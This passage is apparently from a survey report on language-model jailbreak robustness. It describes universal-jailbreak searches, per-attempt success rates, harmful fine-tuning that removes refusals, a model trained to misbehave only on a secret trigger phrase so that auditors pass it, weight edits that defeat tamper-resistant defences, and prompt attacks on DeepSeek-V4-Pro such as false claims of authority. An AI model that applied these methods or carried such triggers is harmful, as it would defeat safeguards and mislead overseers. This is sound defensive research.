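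The requests covered five domains, with 72 requests in each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Timm and colleagues first tried every combination on eight requests per domain. Those that worked on at least half went on to 24 new requests, and those that again worked on at least half went on to all 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in a domain.

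| Model, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost per universal jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

More than three quarters of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in at least one domain. The results differ so much between models that errors in the method are unlikely to have changed which models did better.

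The dollar figures are less reliable. Timm and colleagues calculated the average cost per jailbreak by dividing their spending on queries by the number of jailbreaks found, which implies a total of roughly $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. They also estimated the cost for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak, tests each candidate briefly and then confirms the promising ones on about 100 requests. This estimate is $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain. The claim that both models broke for under $300 is therefore true only of the average cost. Neither measure includes the work of building the software or the cost of replacing banned accounts.

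*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, also states that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok in every domain. This contradicts the full results, in which Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models.

Even that result may be partly due to the automatic judge, which missed a third of the successful biology jailbreaks in a check against human labels. If it missed a third of every method's successes, a method that worked on all 72 requests would score only about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The judge's errors can't fully explain the result, because the expert's combinations included ten universal biology jailbreaks for the previous model, Grok 4.3. The drop from ten to none suggests that Grok's biology safeguards improved. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok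 4.3, or more.

### What it means that two models held

None of the 1,500 combinations was a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in any domain. Timm and colleagues estimate with 95% confidence that finding one by their method would cost at least $14,200, if one exists.

The estimate relies on the "rule of three". If none of n random trials succeeds, the true success rate is probably below about 3/n, which is 0.3% for 1,000 trials. But the techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so as many as 300,000 combinations could still work. Finding one by random search would take many attempts, though a better search method might need fewer.

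Timm and colleagues deliberately left out such searches. They fixed every attack in advance, so none could adapt to the model's refusals. They got the same result for GPT-5.5 as for its successor, although AISI had needed only six hours to find a universal cyber jailbreak for GPT-5.5. OpenAI may have fixed that weakness in the meantime, but six hours of an expert's time would normally cost far less than $14,200.

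*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) applied automated attacks to 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, with a panel of three models as judges. Both Claude models stopped nearly all attacks that merely disguised the text. Most of the successful attacks repeatedly revised the prompt in response to the model's answers.

FAR.AI's comparison is therefore best read as a test of whether developers have put known defences in place. Two of the four companies had done so, after more than a year of work on layered safeguards, but the other two had not in most domains. Missing defences at one company matter beyond that company because a person refused by one model can try another.

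### Success rates per attempt

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models and runs public jailbreaking contests, measures how often a single attempt succeeds. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gave these results for three new models in early December 2026:

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

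A low rate per attempt can still mean a high chance of success for someone who keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability q and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − q)^k

With q = 1.4% and 50 attempts, this is 1 − 0.986^50, or about 51%. With q = 5.7%, it is about 95%.

The risk of a ban changes the calculation. Suppose that each failed attempt has a 10% chance of ending the account, a figure invented for illustration. The chance of succeeding before a ban is then

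0.014 / (0.014 + 0.986 × 0.1) ≈ 12%

The attacker would need about eight accounts on average. Operators can therefore gain a lot from detecting failed attempts, even if the model becomes no harder to jailbreak.

Real attempts are not independent, however. If 1.4% of methods always work and the rest never do, repeating a failed one 50 times achieves nothing, but an attacker who finds a working one can keep using it. Attackers also learn from refusals, which raises their chances on later attempts. The 51% could be much too high for a beginner who repeats the same idea and much too low for an expert.

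Success was uneven in Gray Swan's November 2026 contest. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, 2.8% of which broke a model, but only 1,179 participants (26%) ever succeeded. If each had sent the average of about 1,260 messages, with a 2.8% chance of success each time, practically everyone would have succeeded. Some of those who failed probably sent few messages, but skill must also have varied widely. Success rates ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

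These rates can't show a trend. Gray Swan (2025) reported 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4%, from a contest in spring 2025. But participants in that contest tried to make AI agents misbehave, and the models were different. In the November contest, every message also counted as an attempt, although one jailbreak may take several messages.

### A safety index that also counts harmless requests

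The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, launched on December 1, 2026, combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of similar but harmless requests that it answers, and gives more weight to the refusals (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). Including harmless requests is meant to account for the fact that a model that refused everything would have a perfect record against jailbreaks. The index draws on four public tests and a new one in which the harmful requests use common jailbreak techniques.

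The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, such as CBRN weapons and child abuse. Its combined score is useful for choosing a product but does not measure robustness to attack, because a model can improve its score just by answering more harmless questions. Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their developers' services, with whatever filters those include, and runs downloadable models on its own computers without added filters. A gap between the two groups may therefore come from the filters rather than the models.

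### Comparing and repeating the tests

The word "jailbreak" covers different results in these tests. Anthropic's challenge required detailed answers to all eight questions, FAR.AI required success on three quarters of the requests in a domain, and Gray Swan's rates count single successes. A model could fail on many single requests without having a universal jailbreak, or have a universal jailbreak that only a few people can find. Most of the results predate the severity scale that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, published in November 2026, so readers have to compare the definitions themselves.

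Outsiders can rarely repeat tests of deployed language models, whereas they can re-test most of the image classifiers on RobustBench. A company can change the safeguards around a commercial model without notice, and it eventually withdraws the model. After AISI got past GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, but AISI could not check whether the final safeguards worked because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration problem.

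Testers also have good reasons to keep their methods private. Gray Swan withholds its test questions so that developers can't train on them, and FAR.AI shares the details of its successful attacks only with governments, AI developers and established security researchers. Publishing a working jailbreak for weapons questions would help the people the safeguards are meant to stop. A practical alternative is to have several independent groups test the same fixed version of a system under a shared definition of success, while the developer keeps that version available until they finish. Downloadable models, such as those from the Chinese company DeepSeek, are much easier to re-test, but their developers can't monitor or ban the people who run them.

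## Open weights and harmful fine-tuning

A developer can filter requests and ban attackers only while the model runs on computers the developer controls. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which presents software for testing open models with and without their safeguards, points out that neither access rules nor input and output filters can protect a model once someone has downloaded its weights. The only remaining safeguard is the training in the weights, which that person can also change.

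Attackers usually remove a model's refusals by fine-tuning, which continues its training on a small new set of examples. A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict vast amounts of text. Refusal training comes later and mostly affects when the model uses that knowledge. An attacker therefore doesn't have to teach the model anything dangerous, only undo its refusals, which takes very little data.

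Rando and colleagues note that this attacker is strictly stronger than the usual one in research on adversarial examples, who can change only the input. Against an image classifier, the attack would be trivial, because the attacker could train the network to fail. Defences are also harder to test, because the evaluator has to search over changes to the parameters, and there are often a thousand times as many parameters as values in an input.

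### The 2023 experiments

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. They then measured the share of its answers to 330 harmful requests that GPT-4 gave the worst possible harm score. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, raised that share from 1.8% to 88.8%. For Llama 2 7B Chat, whose weights are public, fine-tuning on ten examples raised it from 0.3% to 50.0% with only five updates to the weights, and 100 examples raised it to 80.0%.

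A larger model was no harder to retrain. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) retrained the model on a single GPU for under $200, including the cost of generating training examples. Its refusal rate on 783 harmful requests fell from 95% to 0.6%. Its scores on two tests of general ability rose by about a point, so the attack hadn't damaged the model. A month later, *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (2023) reported success rates of up to 95% on GPT-4 after fine-tuning on 340 examples through OpenAI's service.

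Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the customer means no harm. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a common set of harmless instructions and answers, the share of the model's answers with the worst harm score rose from 5.5% to 31.8%.

The cost then fell further. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports removing Llama 3 70B's refusals in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. The resulting change fits in a file of under 100 megabytes, so one competent person can share it with others, who can add it to their own copies of the model without repeating the work.

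### Fine-tuning through a developer's own service

A company that fine-tunes a closed model for a customer keeps the weights and can inspect the customer's data. In 2023 this inspection was weak. OpenAI's service accepted all 100 harmful examples in one of Qi and colleagues' training sets, although GPT-4 labelled every one as harmful when asked. *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (2023) reports that by December the filter on GPT-4's fine-tuning service was blocking harmful training sets. However, fine-tuning on harmless sets, which the filter allowed, still raised GPT-4's average harm score from 1.07 to 4.6 out of 5.

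The company can also mix its own safety examples into the customer's data, which cut the share of worst-scored answers from 91.8% to 23.0% in one of Qi and colleagues' tests. It can test the finished model before the customer gets to use it. But Qi and colleagues trained one model that gave the worst-scored answers to only 4.2% of harmful requests in an ordinary test and to 63.3% when the requests included a secret phrase, so auditors who didn't know the phrase would pass it.

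Later attacks also got past the companies' defences. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) combined fine-tuning with known jailbreaks and reached nearly the maximum harm score on models from several major developers, including closed models sold through moderated services. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, identifies the developers as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and reports that mixing a very small proportion of harmful data into harmless data was enough to get past moderation. It also describes an attack on GPT-4 that beat four defences at once: data screening, added safety examples, a test of the finished model and a classifier on its outputs.

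Price is no obstacle to harmful fine-tuning. Fine-tuning GPT-4o costs $25 per million training tokens, according to *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026). At that rate, one pass through 100,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel, costs $2.50.

Newer models have since replaced the ones used in these experiments, and companies may have improved their checks. A company can decline to offer fine-tuning for its most capable models or offer it only to customers it has vetted. But if it sells fine-tuning to anyone who wants it, the hours experts need to jailbreak the ordinary version are a poor measure of how safe the service is.

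### Training a model to resist retraining

Developers of open models have no such checks, so researchers have tried to make the safeguards themselves survive fine-tuning. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, adapted adversarial training to this problem. Their method, TAR, simulates an attacker who changes the weights instead of the input. In simplified form, it looks for parameters θ that minimise

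λ₁ · E[ L₁(attack(θ)) ] + λ₂ · L₂(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the model after a simulated fine-tuning attack of 64 steps (weight updates). L₁ is low if the attacked model still lacks the dangerous knowledge, and E averages over different attacks. L₂ is low if the model still works well on ordinary text, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two. Backpropagating through all 64 steps would take too much computation, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. It computes the update that would improve the attacked model and applies it to the original.

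The choice of L₁ mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to maximize the attacker's training loss, it rose sharply for the first few steps and then fell back, so an attacker who kept training would still have succeeded. They got better results by making the attacked model's predictions as uncertain as possible.

"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" tested TAR on Llama 3 8B against up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack, most of which ran for 500 steps. The dangerous-knowledge scores come from WMDP, a set of questions on expert knowledge related to weapons and hacking. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%.

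| Topic | No defence | Best earlier defence, after attack | TAR, after attack | General knowledge without TAR | General knowledge with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 61.3% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 44.3% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

TAR kept most of the dangerous knowledge hidden, but the model lost an average of 10.6 points on general knowledge. TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% against the ordinary one.

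A later version of the paper claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) then re-tested the released biosecurity model with three of the original attacks, each 1,000 steps long. They ran each attack five times with different random seeds, which determine the chance elements of training. For all three attacks, the best of the five runs raised the biosecurity score above 60%, close to the undefended model's score. The best run is the right one to judge by because an attacker can repeat a failed attack and keep the best result.

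The original average over many attacks also hid a weakness. Of the 28 attacks in the later version of the paper, 20 used the same training data with different settings, and at least one standard variant had already largely broken the defence. Qi, Wei and colleagues suspect that TAR works mainly by making the first steps of retraining unstable, and a more stable training method restored the knowledge every time. Tamirisa and colleagues thought they had avoided a similar failure.

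The model had retained the knowledge. Fine-tuning on harmless text from the set that TAR was supposed to preserve also restored most of it. In an earlier release of the TAR model, changing the question format raised the score from about 25% to over 45% without any fine-tuning. That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because other researchers later found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions. Such guessing can't explain scores above 60%.

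Two 2026 papers suggest that the problem isn't specific to TAR. *TamperBench* (2026), a standard set of tampering tests, found current defences of this type largely unsuccessful. It also cites an earlier observation that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, whereas in outside tests the best defences withstood several hundred.

In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) attacked TAR and SEAM without any fine-tuning. SEAM is designed to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general abilities. Their main attack edits the weights directly to weaken an internal signal linked to refusal. On one set of harmful requests, it succeeded 96% of the time against SEAM and 62% against TAR, compared with 97% against the undefended model. Before the attack, direct requests succeeded at most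 5% of the time against any of the three.

These figures count an attack as successful if any of 96 versions of the edit worked on a request, which gives the automatic judge many chances to mistake a harmless response for a harmful one. A single version chosen in advance still succeeded 84% of the time against SEAM, but only 30% against TAR. TAR's resistance is unclear because the paper reports its HarmBench result as 33% in one table and 77% in another. Training against the edit lowered success rates by 10% to 20%.

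### Leaving dangerous topics out of pretraining

If a model never learned something, an attacker can't recover it by removing refusals. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without text on biology that could help someone make a weapon.

The filter had two stages. The first passed the roughly 92% of documents that contained fewer than two keywords from a list. In the second, a small classifier selected which of the remaining documents to remove. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more keywords.

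The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on the biology test, from which O'Brien and colleagues had removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models still resisted substantially after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as many as defences added after pretraining could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breakers but did not change the filtered models' biology scores.

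O'Brien and colleagues tested attacks of up to 10,000 steps and did not establish how many more the models could withstand. The 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two chips and used less than 0.1% as much text as pretraining. A well-funded group could do far more training. The models were also small and briefly trained by current standards, and a more capable model might infer some of the missing knowledge.

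The filtered models could also use dangerous information in the prompt, and did well on a test that supplied the relevant scientific abstract with each question. Adding circuit breakers prevented this, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little if the user has to find the information first. That is fair for a single fact, but less so if the model can combine many documents that a beginner would not understand.

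Filtering suits subjects that depend on specialised knowledge, perhaps biology most of all. Lermen and colleagues warned in 2023 that filtering would not help where the same ability has good and bad uses. A model that can find and fix software flaws has most of what it needs to exploit them. Models also need no specialised knowledge to write harassment.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Developers can also test before release how dangerous an attacker could make their model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* for gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open models that OpenAI released in August 2025. They assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training data and at least a million dollars to spend on computation, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

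Further training that rewarded compliance brought refusals close to 0% and left general ability intact. Wallace and colleagues then trained the model on biology tasks with a web browser and, separately, on hacking challenges. The biology-trained model scored one point above o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one of four biology tests and below it on the other three. In tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, an open model.

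The hacking training made almost no difference. The original model had never refused these tasks, and most of its failures came from poor planning and poor tool use. In simulated networks, every model failed every task unless it got hints.

OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "high" risk level, at which a model gives beginners meaningful help in making known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk, and OpenAI released it. Their comparison with other open models was cautious, since they gave only gpt-oss the extra training. But they acknowledged that comparing each release with what is already available has a weakness, because several releases could each add a little risk and together reach a dangerous level.

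The test is also relevant to data filtering. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss by about half, yet the model did as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that cut. Halving the data evidently did not keep the knowledge out, but O'Brien and colleagues had tried to remove all such data.

Few developers seem to publish tests of this kind. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found no public documentation that leading developers of open models were thoroughly testing them with the safeguards removed. The result for gpt-oss also doesn't show that the much more capable open models of late 2026 are safe.

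### DeepSeek-V4-Pro

Attackers can get harmful help from some open models without changing the weights. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reports FAR.AI's results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model from China. The model refused every direct request for help with CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, but three prompt-only attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain.

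| Type of attack | Success rate | Attacker's time |
|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model, reused unchanged | 100% | 15 minutes |
| False claim of special authority | 99.6% | 45 minutes |
| Answer started on the model's behalf | 99.6% | 150 minutes |

The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. Struppek and colleagues describe the attackers as low-skilled, meaning that the attacks require little skill, although the testers were researchers. The description clearly fits the first attack, which someone had already posted on social media.

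The attack on the model went through DeepSeek's online service, where the company could have added filters and still can. DeepSeek can't recall or repair the copies that people have downloaded, so a jailbreak that works on those copies will keep working.

### The case against bothering

FAR.AI's tests of closed and open models provide an argument against spending money on jailbreak resistance. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but someone they refuse can use DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a jailbreak that takes 15 minutes. If the open model is just as useful for the task, the closed models' safeguards have prevented nothing, while their developers still pay for the extra computation and their customers still face occasional wrongful refusals.

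This argument holds only if an open model is about as good at the harmful task and the attacker is free to choose which model to use.

The first condition is partly a matter of time. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from general benchmark scores that the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and that the best American open model was about six months behind. For cybersecurity, the research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

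Suppose a closed model first becomes able to break into a certain kind of network in January. With the cybersecurity lag, an open model could do the same by July or August. The closed model's safeguards are a real barrier until the open model catches up, but afterwards they stop only people who can't or won't use the open model. By then, newer closed models will probably have abilities that no open model has matched. So at any time, safeguards mainly limit access to the abilities that closed models gained in roughly the last few months.

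These lags are averages over many tasks, and a dangerous ability may reach open models sooner or later than the average. Neither figure measures how much models help with biological weapons. Data filtering could lengthen the lag for that ability, but only if the developers of the best open models all use it.

### When safeguards on closed models still help

*Trojan-Speak* (2026), a paper on getting past Anthropic's classifiers through fine-tuning, argues that closed models reach dangerous abilities first, so attackers still have a reason to target them. OpenAI's releases in the summer of 2025 support this. The company treated its closed ChatGPT Agent as having reached the high risk level in biology as a precaution, while its open model gpt-oss stayed below o3 on most of the biology tests even after worst-case training. The argument holds until an open model catches up on the ability in question,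 and it fails sooner if the company lets customers fine-tune the closed model without effective checks.

A delay also helps if defenders use the time. In six months they can find and fix many software flaws, if they have access to the better model and people install the updates. Three months is too short to develop a vaccine or change how laboratories screen orders for genetic material. Delay therefore helps more against cyberattacks than biological attacks, unless these slower preparations have already begun. Wallace and colleagues called for investment in such preparations, warning that even small open models might reach the high risk level if progress continued at a similar pace.

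A third reason to keep the safeguards is that some attackers lack the skill or hardware to run the most capable open models. These models have hundreds of billions of parameters, and *Trojan-Speak* counts the need to run them as a barrier. By Lermen and colleagues' figures, a 70-billion-parameter model needs at least 35 gigabytes of graphics memory in a compressed format. At the same rate, a trillion-parameter model would need 500 gigabytes, far more than a home computer has.

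But this barrier disappears when a company hosts the open model with weak safeguards. Anyone with an account could have used the public jailbreak on DeepSeek's service. People also publish versions of open models with refusals already removed, so an attacker needn't know how to fine-tune. The reply is sound for a beginner working alone with an ordinary computer, as long as every company that hosts a strong open model filters requests and bans abusers. The DeepSeek test shows that at least one company did not do this effectively.

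The second condition, that the attacker can choose the model, does not hold for prompt injection, where the victim is the assistant's user. The user has already chosen the assistant and given it access to files and accounts. An equally capable open model can't give the attacker that access, although it may be convenient for practising the attack. Resistance to prompt injection would therefore remain valuable even if open models caught up entirely.

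## Is jailbreak resistance the same problem?

Some developers have made jailbreaks much harder to find, but they cannot prove that their systems are safe. Whether this is progress on the problem that Hendrycks and colleagues listed in 2021 depends on how that problem is understood. Nasr and colleagues treat jailbreaks and adversarial images as one problem in their re-test, while Rando and colleagues argue in a position paper that language models have made the field's problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote both papers and the 2021 list. Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich also co-wrote both papers and gave feedback on the list. The two positions are closer than they sound, and much of their disagreement is about what should count as progress.

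### The two problems side by side

| | Adversarial images | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | The classifier gives the wrong label | The model gives help its developer meant it to refuse, in the opinion of a judge |
| Limits on the attacker | A change of at most ε | Usually none on the wording, though a service can limit attempts |
| Does the correct output depend on the input? | Yes, a cat must be labelled "cat" | Not for answers that are never acceptable, but harmless requests still need an answer |
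| How attackers search | By following gradients, automatically | By hand, with other language models, or with much less reliable gradients |
| Certificates | Yes, for small changes | Only for narrow attacks, such as a few added tokens |
| Can others repeat the test? | Yes, with released weights and public images | Yes for open models, rarely for commercial services |

The third row explains the second. If an attacker replaces a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, "dog" is the right answer and the attack has failed. Researchers therefore had to limit how much an attacker could change the image, and they used the limit, ε, as a rough guarantee that it still showed a cat. Rando and colleagues point out that jailbreaks have no such natural limit, because some answers are unacceptable whatever the user wrote.

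But a chatbot also has to answer harmless requests, and whether a request is harmless depends on what the user asks for.

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, start from a definition broad enough for both problems. The attacker looks for

max over x̃ in C(x) of d( f(x), f(x̃) )

Here x is the original input, C(x) is the set of inputs the attacker may use instead, f is the model, and d measures how much the output changes. For an image classifier, C(x) is every image within ε of x, and d is 1 if the label changes and 0 if it doesn't. For a chatbot, C(x) includes almost any text, and researchers haven't agreed on a formula for d, which would have to measure harm. The two problems have the same form, but only the image version is defined precisely enough to compute with.

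The line between adversarial attacks and jailbreaks may also be in the wrong place. *A frame for thinking about adversarial attacks vs jailbreaks*, a forum post, proposes sorting attacks by what they exploit. One class covers attacks on a model's particular internal circuitry, such as the token strings that GCG finds. By that standard, a GCG string arguably has more in common with an altered photograph than with a persuasive role-play, although the string and the role-play are both jailbreaks.

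### The case for one problem

When Hendrycks and colleagues asked for broader definitions of robustness, they cited Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. That paper defines an adversarial example by the attacker's intention to cause a mistake, however large the change. It sorts attackers by what they may submit:

- **An indistinguishable change:** nobody can tell the altered input from the original.
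- **A change that preserves the content:** someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture, as long as viewers can still enjoy the fight.
- **Any input that looks genuine:** a person banned from a building can wear any disguise that the guards don't notice.
- **Any input with a required payload:** spam has to deliver its advertisement, and malware has to run.
- **Any input at all:** a thief can show a stolen phone anything that might unlock it.

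Gilmer and colleagues could not find a convincing real attack that required changing an input in a way people couldn't notice, although well over fifty papers had studied defences against small perturbations. Jailbreaks are closer to the threats they considered realistic, in which the attacker has more freedom over the input.

Jailbreak resistance also fits how the problem was described in 2021, when Hendrycks and colleagues called for work on attacks that people can see, attacks of unknown form, and attackers who can only query the system. They even applied the term "adversarially robust" to learned reward functions, where there are no labels and the system seeking a high score doesn't have to stay close to an original input.

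Later work mostly groups jailbreaks with adversarial robustness. Nasr and colleagues call jailbreaks and prompt injections "instances of the exact same adversarial machine learning problems" that researchers had studied for a decade. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists jailbreaks under adversarial robustness and names lowering attack success rates as the main challenge. NIST (2025) has a separate category for misuse but keeps it within adversarial machine learning, because the techniques for getting around restrictions are often the same regardless of what the developer restricts.

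The history of failed defences is also similar. In remarks quoted by Willison (2024), Carlini compared the many ways around a refusal to the image problem, which remained unsolved after thousands of papers despite its very simple objective. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, he described an image defence from a leading security conference. Following the gradient that should have raised the model's loss made the model more accurate. He changed one character in the code to reverse the direction, and accuracy under attack fell to 5%, compared with 92% on clean images. This worried Carlini because researchers know more about testing image classifiers than about anything else in the field.

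This history is good evidence that chatbot researchers should be just as suspicious of untested defences. It is weaker evidence that the two problems are the same, because careless testing could produce the same history even if they were quite different.

### The case for a redefinition

The attacks Hendrycks and colleagues described under adversarial robustness caused misclassifications, such as a malware detector passing a malicious program. Gilmer and colleagues also assumed that an attacker succeeds by causing a labelling error. They added that if an attacker had an easier way to succeed without causing such an error, the framework might be missing something important about the system's security.

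Jailbreaks don't seem to aim to make the model give a wrong answer. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon needs the model to get the chemistry right. The decision to answer can still be treated as the error, with "answer" and "refuse" as the two labels. That works, but the correct label then depends on the company's policy, and policies differ. For example, Schwinn and colleagues point to benchmarks that count reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure. Some developers never trained their models to avoid it, so those models may fail without any attack.

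The organisation of the list also suggests that the problem was redefined. Hendrycks and colleagues put the detection of malicious users under monitoring, in a different part of the list. Their closest description of a jailbreak is also there, in a passage on hidden abilities, which warns that future models might easily produce instructions for building bombs "when prompted carefully". They suggested scanning models for dangerous abilities and then preventing or removing them, which is closer to filtering the training data than to resisting clever prompts.

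This is the best textual evidence that they saw jailbreaks as a separate problem, but it is not decisive, because the passage is about abilities that developers haven't noticed and does not discuss attackers getting past a model's refusal. Once a developer adds a classifier that reads prompts and answers, the attacker has to make it label harmful text as harmless. This is ordinary misclassification and closely resembles the malware example.

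The lack of a formal definition of harm is a more lasting difference. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tried to supply a working definition. Its written standard covers eleven kinds of hazard and scores each answer on whether it legitimises or enables the harmful act. Human raters agreed with one another more often than Maple and colleagues had expected, which suggests that harm is less subjective than critics fear. The automatic judges were less reliable and tended to mark safe answers as unsafe. Maple and colleagues also want higher agreement among human raters in the next version, so judgements of harm under their standard are still less certain than labels on photographs.

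### The position paper and its critics

Rando and colleagues presented their paper at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2026. They examined six research areas and marked which of seven challenges each one faces:

| Challenge | Jailbreaks | Prompt injection | Resisting fine-tuning | Poisoned training data | Membership inference | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defining success | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
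| Bounding attacks | yes | yes | yes | yes | – | yes |
| Delimiting data | – | – | – | yes | yes | yes |
| Searching for attacks | yes | yes | yes | yes | – | yes |
| Building principled defences | yes | yes | yes | yes | – | yes |
| Measuring harm and usefulness | yes | yes | yes | yes | – | yes |
| Reproducing results | yes | yes | – | yes | yes | – |

(Membership inference means working out whether a model's training data included a particular item. Unlearning means removing knowledge from a trained model. "Delimiting data" is the difficulty of saying where one training example ends and another begins, which matters little for jailbreaks.)

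The table has no column for image classifiers, so the comparison with the past comes from the paper's text, where Rando and colleagues argue that the image problem had a clear objective, a simple bound and strong automated attacks, yet remains largely unsolved. Some of the table's marks are also debatable. Rando and colleagues mark success as hard to define for prompt injection, but elsewhere they say that the attacker's goal is often clear and that tests can measure it directly.

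Rando and colleagues then discuss four alternative views. The first is that the field only looks worse because it has moved from an academic exercise to real attackers. On this view, researchers could have invented a similar exercise for chatbots, such as jailbreaks limited to an opening of fixed length, but mostly chose not to. Rando and colleagues respond that a loosely defined attack is enough for research meant to expose a real weakness, but research meant to build scientific understanding requires a narrow, measurable problem. They argue that if researchers can't solve the narrow problem, there is little hope of solving the broader one.

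Schwinn and colleagues suggest an example of such a problem. A developer trains a model to withhold a key unless it receives a secret input, and researchers compare how well different algorithms extract the key. The researchers don't have to judge whether an output is harmful, and they know that a solution exists. Schwinn and colleagues admit that success on an exercise like this could give false confidence. People had found simple rewordings that got past most leading models, and the automated attacks had missed them.

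The second view is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks. A classifier has to label pictures of guacamole "guacamole" without giving pictures of cats that label, whereas a chatbot only has to avoid certain answers, whatever the input. Rando and colleagues reply that a chatbot can convey the same knowledge in many forms, including a series of harmless-looking answers, so it is hard to define what it must avoid or to check that it always does. They also doubt defences that look for signs of harm inside the model, because attackers eventually beat similar detectors for adversarial images.

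Schwinn and colleagues are more hopeful on this point. A filter can check the meaning of a chatbot's answer, whereas an image classifier outputs only a label, which gives no sign of whether an attack took place. Later results from commercial classifiers support them, at least on how much effort an attack takes.

A third group would settle for layers of safeguards that make failure rare. Rando and colleagues accept that these layers have protected users, but object that complicated and secret systems prevent rigorous outside tests. The objection is fair, though it concerns what outsiders can know more than how secure the systems are. Outside testing has also proved more feasible than some expected. In February 2025, Schwinn and colleagues predicted that few people would re-test language-model defences because doing so takes so much computation. Eight months later, Nasr and colleagues published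 their re-test of twelve defences.

The last view is that progress is already happening, since newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues reply that this may be true of the average case, but the worst case has barely improved. They therefore overstate their argument in their title, where they deny any progress.

### Average-case and worst-case progress

The distinction is easier to see in symbols. Let s(a, r) be 1 if attack a works on request r, and 0 if it fails. Studies of jailbreaks report at least three different quantities:

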